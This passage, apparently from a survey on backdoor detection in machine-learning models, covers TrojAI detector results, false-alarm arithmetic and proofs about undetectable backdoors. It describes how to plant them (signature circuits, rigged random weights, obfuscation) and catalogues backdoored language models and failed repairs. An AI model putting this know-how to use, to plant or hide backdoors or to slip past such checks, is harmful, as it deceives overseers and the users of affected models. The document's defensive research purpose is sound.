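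In the remaining attack, the AUC was 0.61. That attack had poisoned 5% of the images, so a random half of the dataset already contained so many that adding one more made little difference. To illustrate, suppose the backdoor's strength follows the made-up curve $g(k) = 1 - e^{-k/500}$, where $k$ is the number of poisoned images in the training set. The slope is then the effect of adding one more. If the full dataset has 750 poisoned images, a random half contains about 375, and the slope there is 47% of its initial value. If it has 2,500, a half contains about 1,250, and the slope falls to 8%. Training on 30% of the data instead raises it to 22%. When Khaddaj and colleagues made the same change, the AUC rose to 0.99. However, they had found the problem by looking at the poisoned images, which someone checking a real dataset couldn't identify in advance. That person would have to try several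 shares of the data and train 100,000 networks for each.

Their full method must find the poisoned group without help. It searches for images whose presence in training most raises the scores of the others in the group, removes the 10% of images that turn up most often (20% in the difficult case), and retrains. In all eight cases, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In three of the four attacks that changed labels, spectral signatures left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or less.

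The method does not show whether an attacker planted the feature it finds. If grass were the strongest feature, the method would remove photographs of cows on grass. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger anyway. That reasoning is sensible for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier cheated. An attacker could also evade the method by planting a backdoor weaker than the strongest natural feature.

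### Detectors are trained models too

Many detectors learn from example models, so they can overfit like any other classifier. TrojAI measured this in its fourth round, which ran detectors for image classifiers on the training models, the test models and a holdout set. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the others, and met the round's target. The teams did no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had not made them overfit to the leaderboard.

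The evaluators also tested the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, yet detectors that did well in round 3 did poorly on round 4 models. However, some of one team's round 4 submissions also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models. These comparisons used cross-entropy, so some detectors may have ranked the models better than their scores suggest.

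Later analysis found that many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source dataset changed. They were much more sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Someone who receives a model from a supplier may know none of these except the accuracy.

Mahmoud and colleagues agree that most methods generalize poorly to new backdoors, but a classifier they trained on sparse-autoencoder features from a single backdoor also recognized backdoors with other behaviors and in other models. It did better than detectors based on weights or ordinary activations. The result suggests that the choice of features matters as much as the number of examples. However, an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses could try to avoid them.

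### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's official test sets contained only strong backdoors, because NIST set aside models whose triggers were too unreliable. The evaluators later used these rejected models to test whether detectors missed weaker backdoors.

In a question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions, where 1 means the target answer appeared every time. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every team's submissions on these rejected models, and the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors that did well on strong backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the others.

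The results were worse in a language-model round. Detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, which held only 12 models. On 12 other models with weaker backdoors, their AUCs varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. A backdoor counted as weaker if its trigger worked less than 95% of the time, so some may still have been quite reliable. The figures are also imprecise because there were so few models. If the comparison used six clean models, a detector that guesses would typically have an AUC between 0.35 and 0.65.

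*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a detector on adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior. The detector tries 21 phrases and records how often each one produces the bad behavior. The highest rate was 2% in a clean adapter, 28% in one trained with 15 poisoned examples and 53% in one trained with 20. With five poisoned examples it was 2%, a correct result because that attack had not created a working backdoor. A cutoff of 50% would miss the adapter trained with 15 poisoned examples, although an attacker could still use it. The test was easier than a real search because the 21 phrases included the actual trigger.

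### Why most alarms can be false

Take a scanner that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and run it on 10,000 models of which 10 have a backdoor. On average it raises

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990 = 9.5 + 199.8 \approx 209$$

alarms, of which only 9 or 10 are real. The same scanner looks far better in a test where half of the models are backdoored, as in most of TrojAI's rounds:

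| Backdoored models in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 200 | 0.5% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that false alarms limit the usefulness of systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, because break-ins are rare. The same is true of scanners that look for backdoored models. If 10 of about 10,000 models were backdoored, a scanner that caught all 10 but had a 2% false alarm rate would also raise about 200 false alarms. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real.

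Such a low rate is hard to verify. A scanner has to check about 150 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 2%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Microsoft's trigger scanner checked 13 without a false alarm, and TrojAI's largest test set had 252 clean models. A high AUC doesn't show that the rate is low enough either, because AUC averages over all possible cutoffs, and someone screening thousands of models needs a cutoff that almost no clean model exceeds.

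### What to do with an alarm

If a scanner flags 95% of backdoored models and 2% of clean ones, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by $0.95/0.02 = 47.5$. If one model in a thousand is backdoored, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:21, a probability of 4.5%. If the model came from a supplier whose systems were recently hacked, and the checker already put the probability at 10%, the same alarm raises it to 84%. The checker should therefore consider the model's history when deciding how seriously to take an alarm.

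A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, so it should use a different method. Suppose the two have the same error rates and their mistakes are independent. Of the 209 flagged models, the second would flag about 9 backdoored models and 4 clean ones, so 69% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. If half of the first detector's false alarms came from natural triggers that both detectors find, about 102 clean models would remain and the share would fall to 8%. In TrojAI's third round, combining detectors from several teams lowered the cross-entropy on holdout models to 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best single team.

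Repeating a scan is also worthwhile when the detector starts its search from random values. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) ran each image detector with five random seeds for this reason. It found that two earlier detectors, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, raised far more false alarms than its own methods.

If the detector produces a candidate trigger, the checker should test it on new inputs, because a trigger can overfit to the inputs used to find it. A trigger that still works is a real weakness, whether an attacker planted it or it arose in normal training. The checker can then try it on independently trained models for the same task. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that most of the natural triggers built on three CIFAR-10 networks worked more than 70% of the time on other networks trained on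 the same data. A trigger that works on only one supplier's model is therefore more suspicious. The test isn't conclusive, since poison in a shared public dataset could affect every model trained on it.

### Whether the origin matters for repair

Developers can retrain a model on a known trigger whether or not somebody planted it, but for other repairs the trigger's origin matters a lot. Pruning followed by fine-tuning on clean data hardly removed natural backdoors, which probably rely on features the model also uses for its normal task.

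Model hardening does better. It generates new triggers during training and teaches the model to ignore them. The table shows how often several kinds of natural trigger still worked in a CIFAR-10 network after hardening against small patches or against changes of image style:

| | Original | Hardened against patches | Hardened against style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
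| Patch that varies by image | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Mixture of two images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Color filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Sunrise style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |

The results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that hardening can remove the backdoors it studied. A patch that works 27% of the time is still useful to an attacker, and hardening against one kind of trigger gave only partial protection against others.

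A backdoor's origin matters most when the owner can retrain from scratch. Removing the poisoned examples first should prevent a planted backdoor from returning, but a natural one will probably come back if the training data still contains the shortcut. To remove the shortcut, the owner of the cow classifier needs photographs of cows in other places and of other animals on grass. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models of program code, where natural backdoors came from individual tokens that happened to predict the label.

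An owner who finds a planted backdoor should also investigate the supplier and any other models from the same source. The attacker may have left a second trigger, possibly one that only the holder of a secret key can use, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes. An owner who traces an alarm to a shortcut in public data should assume that other people can find it too, because natural weaknesses can be exploited without a key.

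## What has been proved about the limits of detection and removal

Every detector and repair method described so far fails on some backdoors. Better methods would fix some of these failures, but cryptographers and learning theorists have proved that others are unavoidable against an attacker with enough control over training. They have also found settings where the defender almost certainly wins.

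### A signature check hidden in a classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to sell loan approvals on the side, and the simplest backdoor for doing so uses a checksum.

In a toy version, an application consists of nine bits in three groups of three. The company adds to the classifier a small circuit that counts the ones in each group. If the counts are odd, even and odd, in that order, the circuit overrides the classifier and approves the loan. Otherwise the classifier's decision stands. The application 110 011 000 has an even count in every group, so the company tells its customer to change one bit in the first group and one in the last. The result, 100 011 001, is approved.

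A random application passes this check one time in eight, so the bank would soon notice. With 128 groups the chance is $2^{-128}$. A tester who tried a billion applications per second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{20}$ of setting off the circuit. The company still never has to change more than 128 bits. Choosing test inputs more cleverly doesn't help, because until one of them sets off the circuit, every reply is the same as the clean classifier's and contains no information about the secret pattern.

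The pattern is still in the weights, where anyone who reads the network can find it and use it. A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker. Signature schemes have a secret key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The backdoored classifier reads its input as a message $w$, a desired answer $y$ (0 or 1) and a possible signature $\sigma$, and computes

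$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the clean classifier.

If an efficient tester found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, that input would contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. Finding such an input is therefore infeasible if forgery is infeasible, even for a tester who has the clean classifier for comparison. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptography needs the same assumption.

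The same argument also rules out trigger inversion. The weights contain only the public key, so a search that used them to reconstruct a working trigger would again have to forge a signature. But someone who reads the network may recognize the circuit that checks signatures and conclude that the network has a backdoor, even though they can't use it. The backdoor is therefore undetectable only to someone limited to the network's outputs.

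Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. The same paper shows how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a constant factor increase in size, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then doesn't change any of the weights. The construction makes the network robust to a change in any single weight, so adding noise to many weights at once might still defeat it. A network that did not change at all under fine-tuning would also look very suspicious.

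### Backdoors that survive a reading of the weights

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder, and the known constructions work only for particular kinds of network. One of those in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* applies to networks with a single hidden layer of cosines,

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

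An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but rigs the random draw so that, for a secret vector $k$, every $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts each cosine by half a period, which flips its sign and so flips the classification. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from honestly drawn ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

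Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and learn $k$. More seriously, people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, instead hide a signature check with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly discover certain details of how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this method is far too inefficient for practical use and requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their models too. A buyer could refuse obfuscated models.

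Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks, and even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly detect it. It requires three things:

- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.
- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a matrix $A$ with far fewer rows, $m$. The entries of $A$ are random draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
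- The later layers can be trained in any way, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much.

The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ of plus and minus ones, then draws each row $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ under the condition that $a_i \cdot z$ is tiny. Then $A(x+z) \approx Ax$ for every input $x$, so the network gives $x$ and $x + z$ almost the same output. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, $a_i \cdot z$ would typically have magnitude around 100 without this condition. In the backdoored matrix, its magnitude is around $100/2^{100}$, or $10^{-28}$, up to constant factors.

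Almost every honest matrix also has vectors like $z$, so having one does not show that a matrix is backdoored. Some of the $2^n$ vectors of plus and minus ones nearly cancel by chance. Let $N(A)$ be the number that do so for a matrix $A$. The attacker's procedure produces each matrix with probability proportional to $N(A)$ times its honest probability. If $N(A)$ were the same for every matrix, the backdoored matrices would have exactly the honest distribution.

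The main work of the proof is to show that $N(A)$ varies little. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Here it satisfies

$$d_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(A)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N(A)]^2}} .$$

If the average of $N(A)^2$ exceeds the square of the average of $N(A)$ by 2%, the distance is at most 0.10. A tester given one model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored can then be right at most 55% of the time.

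In general the distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This is small when the first layer compresses a lot, but far larger than the checksum's $2^{-128}$. Bogdanov and colleagues also give an efficient test whose advantage is about as large as this distance. For $n/m = 100$, someone who could examine several hundred models from one supplier might therefore be able to detect the backdoors.

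If learning with errors is hard, as Bogdanov and colleagues and much of post-quantum cryptography assume, then finding $z$ from the matrix alone is infeasible. Honestly trained networks of this kind contain the same weakness, and the backdoor is somebody's knowledge of where it is, which is not stored in the weights. An honest developer can also use this knowledge, by revealing $z$ later to prove who trained the model.

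The result is narrower than its title may suggest. It applies to networks whose first layer is untrained, and most networks train theirs. The backdoor also makes the network treat an altered input like the original, rather than produce an answer the attacker chooses. In a photograph, adding $z$ changes each pixel value by only one level out of 256, which should not affect the output much even without a backdoor. The attacker can make a larger change by adding $20z$, because the first layer is linear and the change in its output is still practically zero, at $20 \times 10^{-28}$.

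### No detector for every attacker

Each of these constructions hides one particular backdoor. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether one detector could work against all attackers. Their analysis does not use cryptography.

In the setup used by Pichler and colleagues, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$, and a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a share $\gamma$ of them with draws from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector has to determine the result of the toss, so an error rate of one half is no better than chance. It gets the full training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$, which is more than a real detector would have. The total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$ must also be at least $1-\beta$, which makes the two distributions very different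 when $\beta$ is small.

Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some pair $P_0$ and $P_b$ on which it does no better than guessing. With a finite number $|X|$ of possible examples, a detector with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ on every pair needs a training set of size

$$N \ge -\frac{L}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4} + (\beta|X| - 1)\,L}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

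A simple attack shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random tenth of them and draws the whole training set from that tenth, which makes the distance 0.9. As long as no example appears twice, the poisoned set looks like a random collection of different examples, just as clean data would. The detector therefore needs repeats, which start to appear at around $\sqrt{\beta|X|}$ examples, by the same arithmetic as in the birthday problem.

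For $\beta = 0.1$ and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives these minimum sizes:

| Data | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A small table | 1,000 | 12 |
| Twenty yes-or-no columns | about 1 million | about 410 |
| Black-and-white images, 28 by 28 pixels | $10^{236}$ | $4 \times 10^{117}$ |

These sizes are necessary but may be far from enough. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection always works with enough data when $|X|$ is finite. For the small table and 1% poison, their formula for how much is enough gives about 61 billion examples.

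The theorem is about the worst case. It also makes the attacker's task easier by requiring only that $P_b$ differ from $P_0$, so the poison need not implant a working rule. Pichler and colleagues partly address this with an example of an effective attack. Their detector checks whether two-dimensional data has the right distribution along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of the poisoned points and moves them so that this distribution stays the same. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, and the detector did not flag the data.

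They say detection can work in specific scenarios, but conclude that every detector has to assume something about the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues had argued the same for methods that search training data.

### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

Defenders can do better if they only have to recognize a trigger at the moment of use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

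1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger, an input $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must answer differently from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

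The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could start with a function that already had an oddity at $x^*$ and "backdoor" it by moving the oddity elsewhere. The defender could not then tell the original from the altered version.

The defender relearns the function from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs labeled by the suspect function, and uses only these examples to predict the answer for the input in question. A sample of this size has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which $f^*$ differs from $f$. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

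How well this works depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender fails with probability at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For $d = 100$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this is 0.15%. Christiano and colleagues prove that no strategy can reduce the failure probability below a constant multiple of $d\varepsilon$ in the worst case, so defense becomes impossible once $\varepsilon$ is around $1/d$.

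Modern networks have a very large $d$. An image network that can learn 50,000 random labels suggests a value of at least 50,000. The bound then guarantees a failure rate of 1% only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 75 million. Unusually, a rarer trigger helps the defender here. A function that breaks its own pattern on very few inputs is a strange member of its class, and relearning tends to produce a more normal one. (Memorization capacity, by comparison, determines whether there is room for a backdoor at all.)

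The general version of this defense takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient if there is an efficient algorithm for learning the class. Defense can also be easier than learning. The clearest example is small decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and give an answer at a leaf.

Suppose the models are decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random. A leaf 21 or more questions deep receives at most $2^{-21}$ of the inputs, so a random input ends up that deep less than 0.05% of the time. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the clean tree and one at depth $k^*$ in the backdoored tree, at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them. If the trees may disagree on at most $2^{-41}$ of the inputs, $k + k^*$ must be at least 41. The trigger was random, so $k$ is almost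 certainly 20 or less, and $k^*$ is then at least 21. The defender can therefore check an input for the trigger by running the tree once and raising an alarm if the input reaches a leaf at depth 21 or more.

Assuming that one-way functions exist and that efficient obfuscation is possible, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can detect backdoors in general programs of moderate size noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the full code and the trigger. In their proof, the clean function is an obfuscated program whose answers look random, and the backdoored function is an obfuscated version of that program with one answer flipped.

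### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe methods that use a model only in ways that a backdoor can't affect much, without checking whether the model has one. They compare this approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Suppose the correct output is $2x + 1$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, and a suspect model is correct except very close to $x = 7$, where it outputs 100. A defender who needs the value at 7 runs the model on two random points instead. If these are 2 and 4, the model outputs 5 and 9, and the straight line through these two results gives the correct value, 15, at $x = 7$. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median protects against an occasional pair that includes a corrupted point.

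Goldwasser and colleagues show how the defender can pick two random points on a line through the input of interest so that each point, taken by itself, is uniformly distributed. An accurate model has to be correct on most such points, whatever the attacker did to the input of interest. The number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of input variables, $n$, and the defender needs no labeled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to $n$.

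But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the correct one, the basic method needs a model whose error is at most $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. For 100 input variables and $\delta = 1$, that is 0.0005. A similar method exists for polynomials, and its errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. Any function whose inputs are each 0 or 1 can be written as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether a particular group of inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. The method assumes that each weight in the true function is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size, and that the suspect model's mean squared error is at most $(\tau/6)^2$. Each weight in the suspect is then within $\tau/3$ of the true one, so the attacker cannot hide any parity that has a nonzero weight in the true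 function. The defender queries the suspect to find the parities with large weights, then re-estimates those weights from clean data. Except with negligible probability, the attacker has no influence on the result. The method covers shallow decision trees, among other functions.

Both methods assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and that the right answers follow a simple known form, at least approximately. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the right answers have no pattern, knowing a model's answer on one input doesn't help with any other, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal is then no easier than learning from scratch. Photographs and ordinary text have structure, but nobody can write it down as a polynomial.

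In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues offer a different defense, smoothing, which averages a model's answers over random points near the input. They prove that a small change to the input then has little effect on the output. But an attacker who knows how widely the points are spread can use a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that an attacker who targets one particular input can corrupt the model's answers at all the points around it, so that smoothing returns the wrong answer.

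### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified detector is proven to catch every backdoor of a certain kind. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) built the first one for trained image classifiers in *CBD*. It works because a robust trigger also affects nearby images.

The detector takes one image from each class, makes many noisy copies of it, and records the share of copies that the classifier assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the images and uses the largest average as its score. In a clean classifier with four classes, the score should be close to 0.25, because each noisy image mostly stays in its own class. If noise pushes images from the other three classes into the backdoor's target class 40% of the time, the score is about $(1 + 3 \times 0.4)/4 = 0.55$. The defender sets the alarm threshold by training some clean models on a small dataset and computing their scores.

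Let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise, $s$ the threshold, $\Delta$ the largest change that the trigger makes to an image, and $\pi$ the lowest rate at which the trigger still works under noise. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$, $s = 0.4$ and $\pi = 0.95$, the limit on $\Delta$ is 1.90. If the trigger works only 70% of the time under noise, the limit falls to 0.78.

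The table shows the results for random patterns with a $\Delta$ of at most 0.75 that worked on more than 90% of images:

| Dataset | Detected | Guaranteed in advance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

A $\Delta$ of 0.75 is a very small change. Turning one black pixel white gives a $\Delta$ of 1.7 if color values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee also excludes models with several triggers or target classes. A defender can't check whether the guarantee applies to a particular model, because $\Delta$ and $\pi$ depend on the unknown trigger. If the detector finds no backdoor, the defender can rule out only backdoors whose triggers are small and robust enough to satisfy the inequality.

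Guarantees against false alarms are easier to get because they concern clean data, which the defender can collect. The detector of Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, checks each input as it arrives. It keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$ by flagging only inputs that score higher than a share

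$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $n$ clean ones. With 1,000 clean inputs and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.043. A guarantee of 5% false alarms therefore means flagging only inputs that outscore 99.3% of the clean ones, and a guarantee of 1% would take more than 18,000 clean inputs. Xian and colleagues state that nobody can prove a similar guarantee for the share of triggers caught without assuming something about the triggers.

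### What this means for ordinary poisoning

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This risk should be taken seriously because the trainer can edit the weights directly as well as poison the data, and the paper shows that a signature check fits into a network only four layers deep. Researchers may also find ways to put undetectable backdoors in more ordinary networks. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a recent method for pretrained image classifiers, although its backdoors are undetectable only to testers with limited computing power.

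Someone who plants poisoned web pages is in a much weaker position, because they can't choose the random numbers or add a circuit and have to rely on gradient descent to learn the rule from examples. Rules learned this way are often imprecise, so part of a trigger can activate them, whereas a digital signature with one wrong bit is invalid. The 2022 paper says that backdoors from poisoned data are probably detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures find them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

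The second view fits the evidence on poisoned models better, but nobody has proved that ordinary poisoning must leave traces a defender can find, and the scanners that work today have missed some poisoned models. The impossibility results matter most when the supplier controlled the training and had a motive to cheat. In that case, a clean scan is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, and the buyer needs some control over the training.

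*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that the buyer provide the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This would stop the attacks that rig the random numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the proof helps much less if the buyer also relies on the supplier to choose the data and the method.

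## Cataloguing the known cases

No detector works against every attacker, so a clean scan is informative only to someone who knows which backdoors the detector can find. The results showing what each detector can find are scattered over many papers, and even specialists lose track of them. For example, Hughes and colleagues say that an earlier benchmark, *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), did not evaluate defenses, although it tested seven. A catalogue would collect known cases in one format, so that someone checking a model could look up which faults a method has found, which it has missed and which it has not been tested on.

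### What an entry should contain

Each entry describes one fault in one model, using the ten fields that form the rows of the table below. The fixed-phrase entry comes from BackdoorLLM, a collection of more than 200 experiments on language models. The meaning-based entry comes from ToxScreen, the set of about 800 backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues built. The contaminated-benchmark entry covers HumanEval, whose contamination *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured in a Baidu model.

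| Field | Fixed phrase | Meaning-based trigger | Contaminated benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault | Planted backdoor | Planted backdoor | Overfitting to leaked test questions |
| How it arose | Researchers fine-tuned the model on poisoned instructions | Researchers fine-tuned the model on hostile answers about one person | The training data contained the test; nobody outside knows how it got there |
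| Trigger or affected data | One fixed word | Any discussion of Elon Musk | HumanEval, a set of programming problems |
| Effect and rate | Refuses requests: 94.5% with the word, 2.5% without | Negative about Musk in 97% of answers that discuss him, 0% without the trigger | Reproduces 96.3% of the problems |
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
| Checker's access | Weights, plus the trigger to measure the result | Weights and the feared behavior, but no training data | The model's outputs and the test set |
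| Methods that found or missed it | A language model acting as judge did poorly at spotting triggered prompts | Token searches have no inserted token to find; a truthfulness test may show a shift | Letting the model write on after an answer exposed it |
| False-alarm rate | No figure in the main results | No figure in the main results | No figure, but exact matches are unlikely by chance |
| Repairs tried | Success rate afterward: quantization 97.9%, fine-tuning 70.1%, pruning 22.0%, altered decoding 21.5%, CROW 11.7%, CleanGen 0.1% | Pruning, with no separate result for this behavior | None; researchers only recalculated the score |
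| What remained | With CleanGen, the backdoor itself, since CleanGen corrects the text and not the weights | Unknown | The memorized problems; average score 68.55 instead of 85.17 |

The emptier cells are also useful because they show what to test next. Hughes and colleagues write that searches over tokens cannot find the Musk backdoor. This claim may be too strong, since a tester who asked the model about many famous people would have a good chance of noticing the backdoor.

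Each behavior needs its own entry, even if the model and the attack are the same. CROW worked well when the one-word trigger caused refusals, but when the same kind of attack made the same model comply with harmful requests, CROW lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 87.9% to 81.8%.

BackdoorLLM's table of repairs seems to contain a mistake that makes this failure easy to overlook. The table gives the harmful-request backdoors an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96.1% before repair, but all five figures behind that average are identical to those for a different behavior, getting the sentiment of a text wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, the harmful-request backdoors average 84.2%. Against that baseline, five of the six repairs did essentially nothing, leaving averages between 83.0% and 85.7%. BackdoorLLM also reports that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the ASR, which is true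 only with the lower baseline. The sixth repair, CleanGen, reduced the average to 42.2%. Even without a trigger, the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests.

The rate field also determines what counts as a missed detection. In two of Hughes and colleagues' six base models, the best versions of the negative-tone backdoor reached an ASR of only 5% and 8%. A scanner that doesn't flag those versions has missed little, because the backdoor rarely works. ToxScreen's total of 800 models therefore overstates how many real tests it offers.

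Attack success rates (ASRs) also depend on who measures them and how. For backdoors that stop Llama 3.1 8B from refusing, ToxScreen gives 82% as the highest ASR in its overview but 97% for one trigger in its token search. Different prompts or scoring methods could explain this, so an entry should name both.

An entry should also give the model's accuracy and how its developers trained it. These may matter more than its type and size, since TrojAI's detectors were more sensitive to accuracy and training than to architecture. In the image round of February 2021, Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to detect in less accurate models.

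### What the existing collections record

Several public collections already do part of this work. The table shows how they treat the three kinds of result that are easiest to lose.

| Collection | What it collects | Failed detections | Failed repairs | Accidental faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI model sets | Trained models, clean and backdoored | Scores of all submissions | Scores in the repair rounds | Present, but not labeled |
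| BackdoorLLM | Attacks and defenses on language models | One detector | Yes, for five attacks | No |
| ToxScreen | Backdoored language models with clean controls | Yes, with the trigger's rank | Pruning only | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques of attackers, with case studies | Not systematically | Not systematically | Outside its main purpose |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Classes of attack and defense | General limits, not cases | General limits, not cases | Outside its main purpose |
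| Incident databases | Reports of harm | Only if someone reports harm | Rarely | Yes |

TrojAI's sets, which NIST publishes, are the largest. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), users can download a round's training, test and holdout models, with a few clean examples for each. But only 194 of the 19,264 models (1%) come from the rounds on large language models. A detector's results on TrojAI therefore mostly show how it performs on image classifiers, older language models and small networks for games or security tasks.

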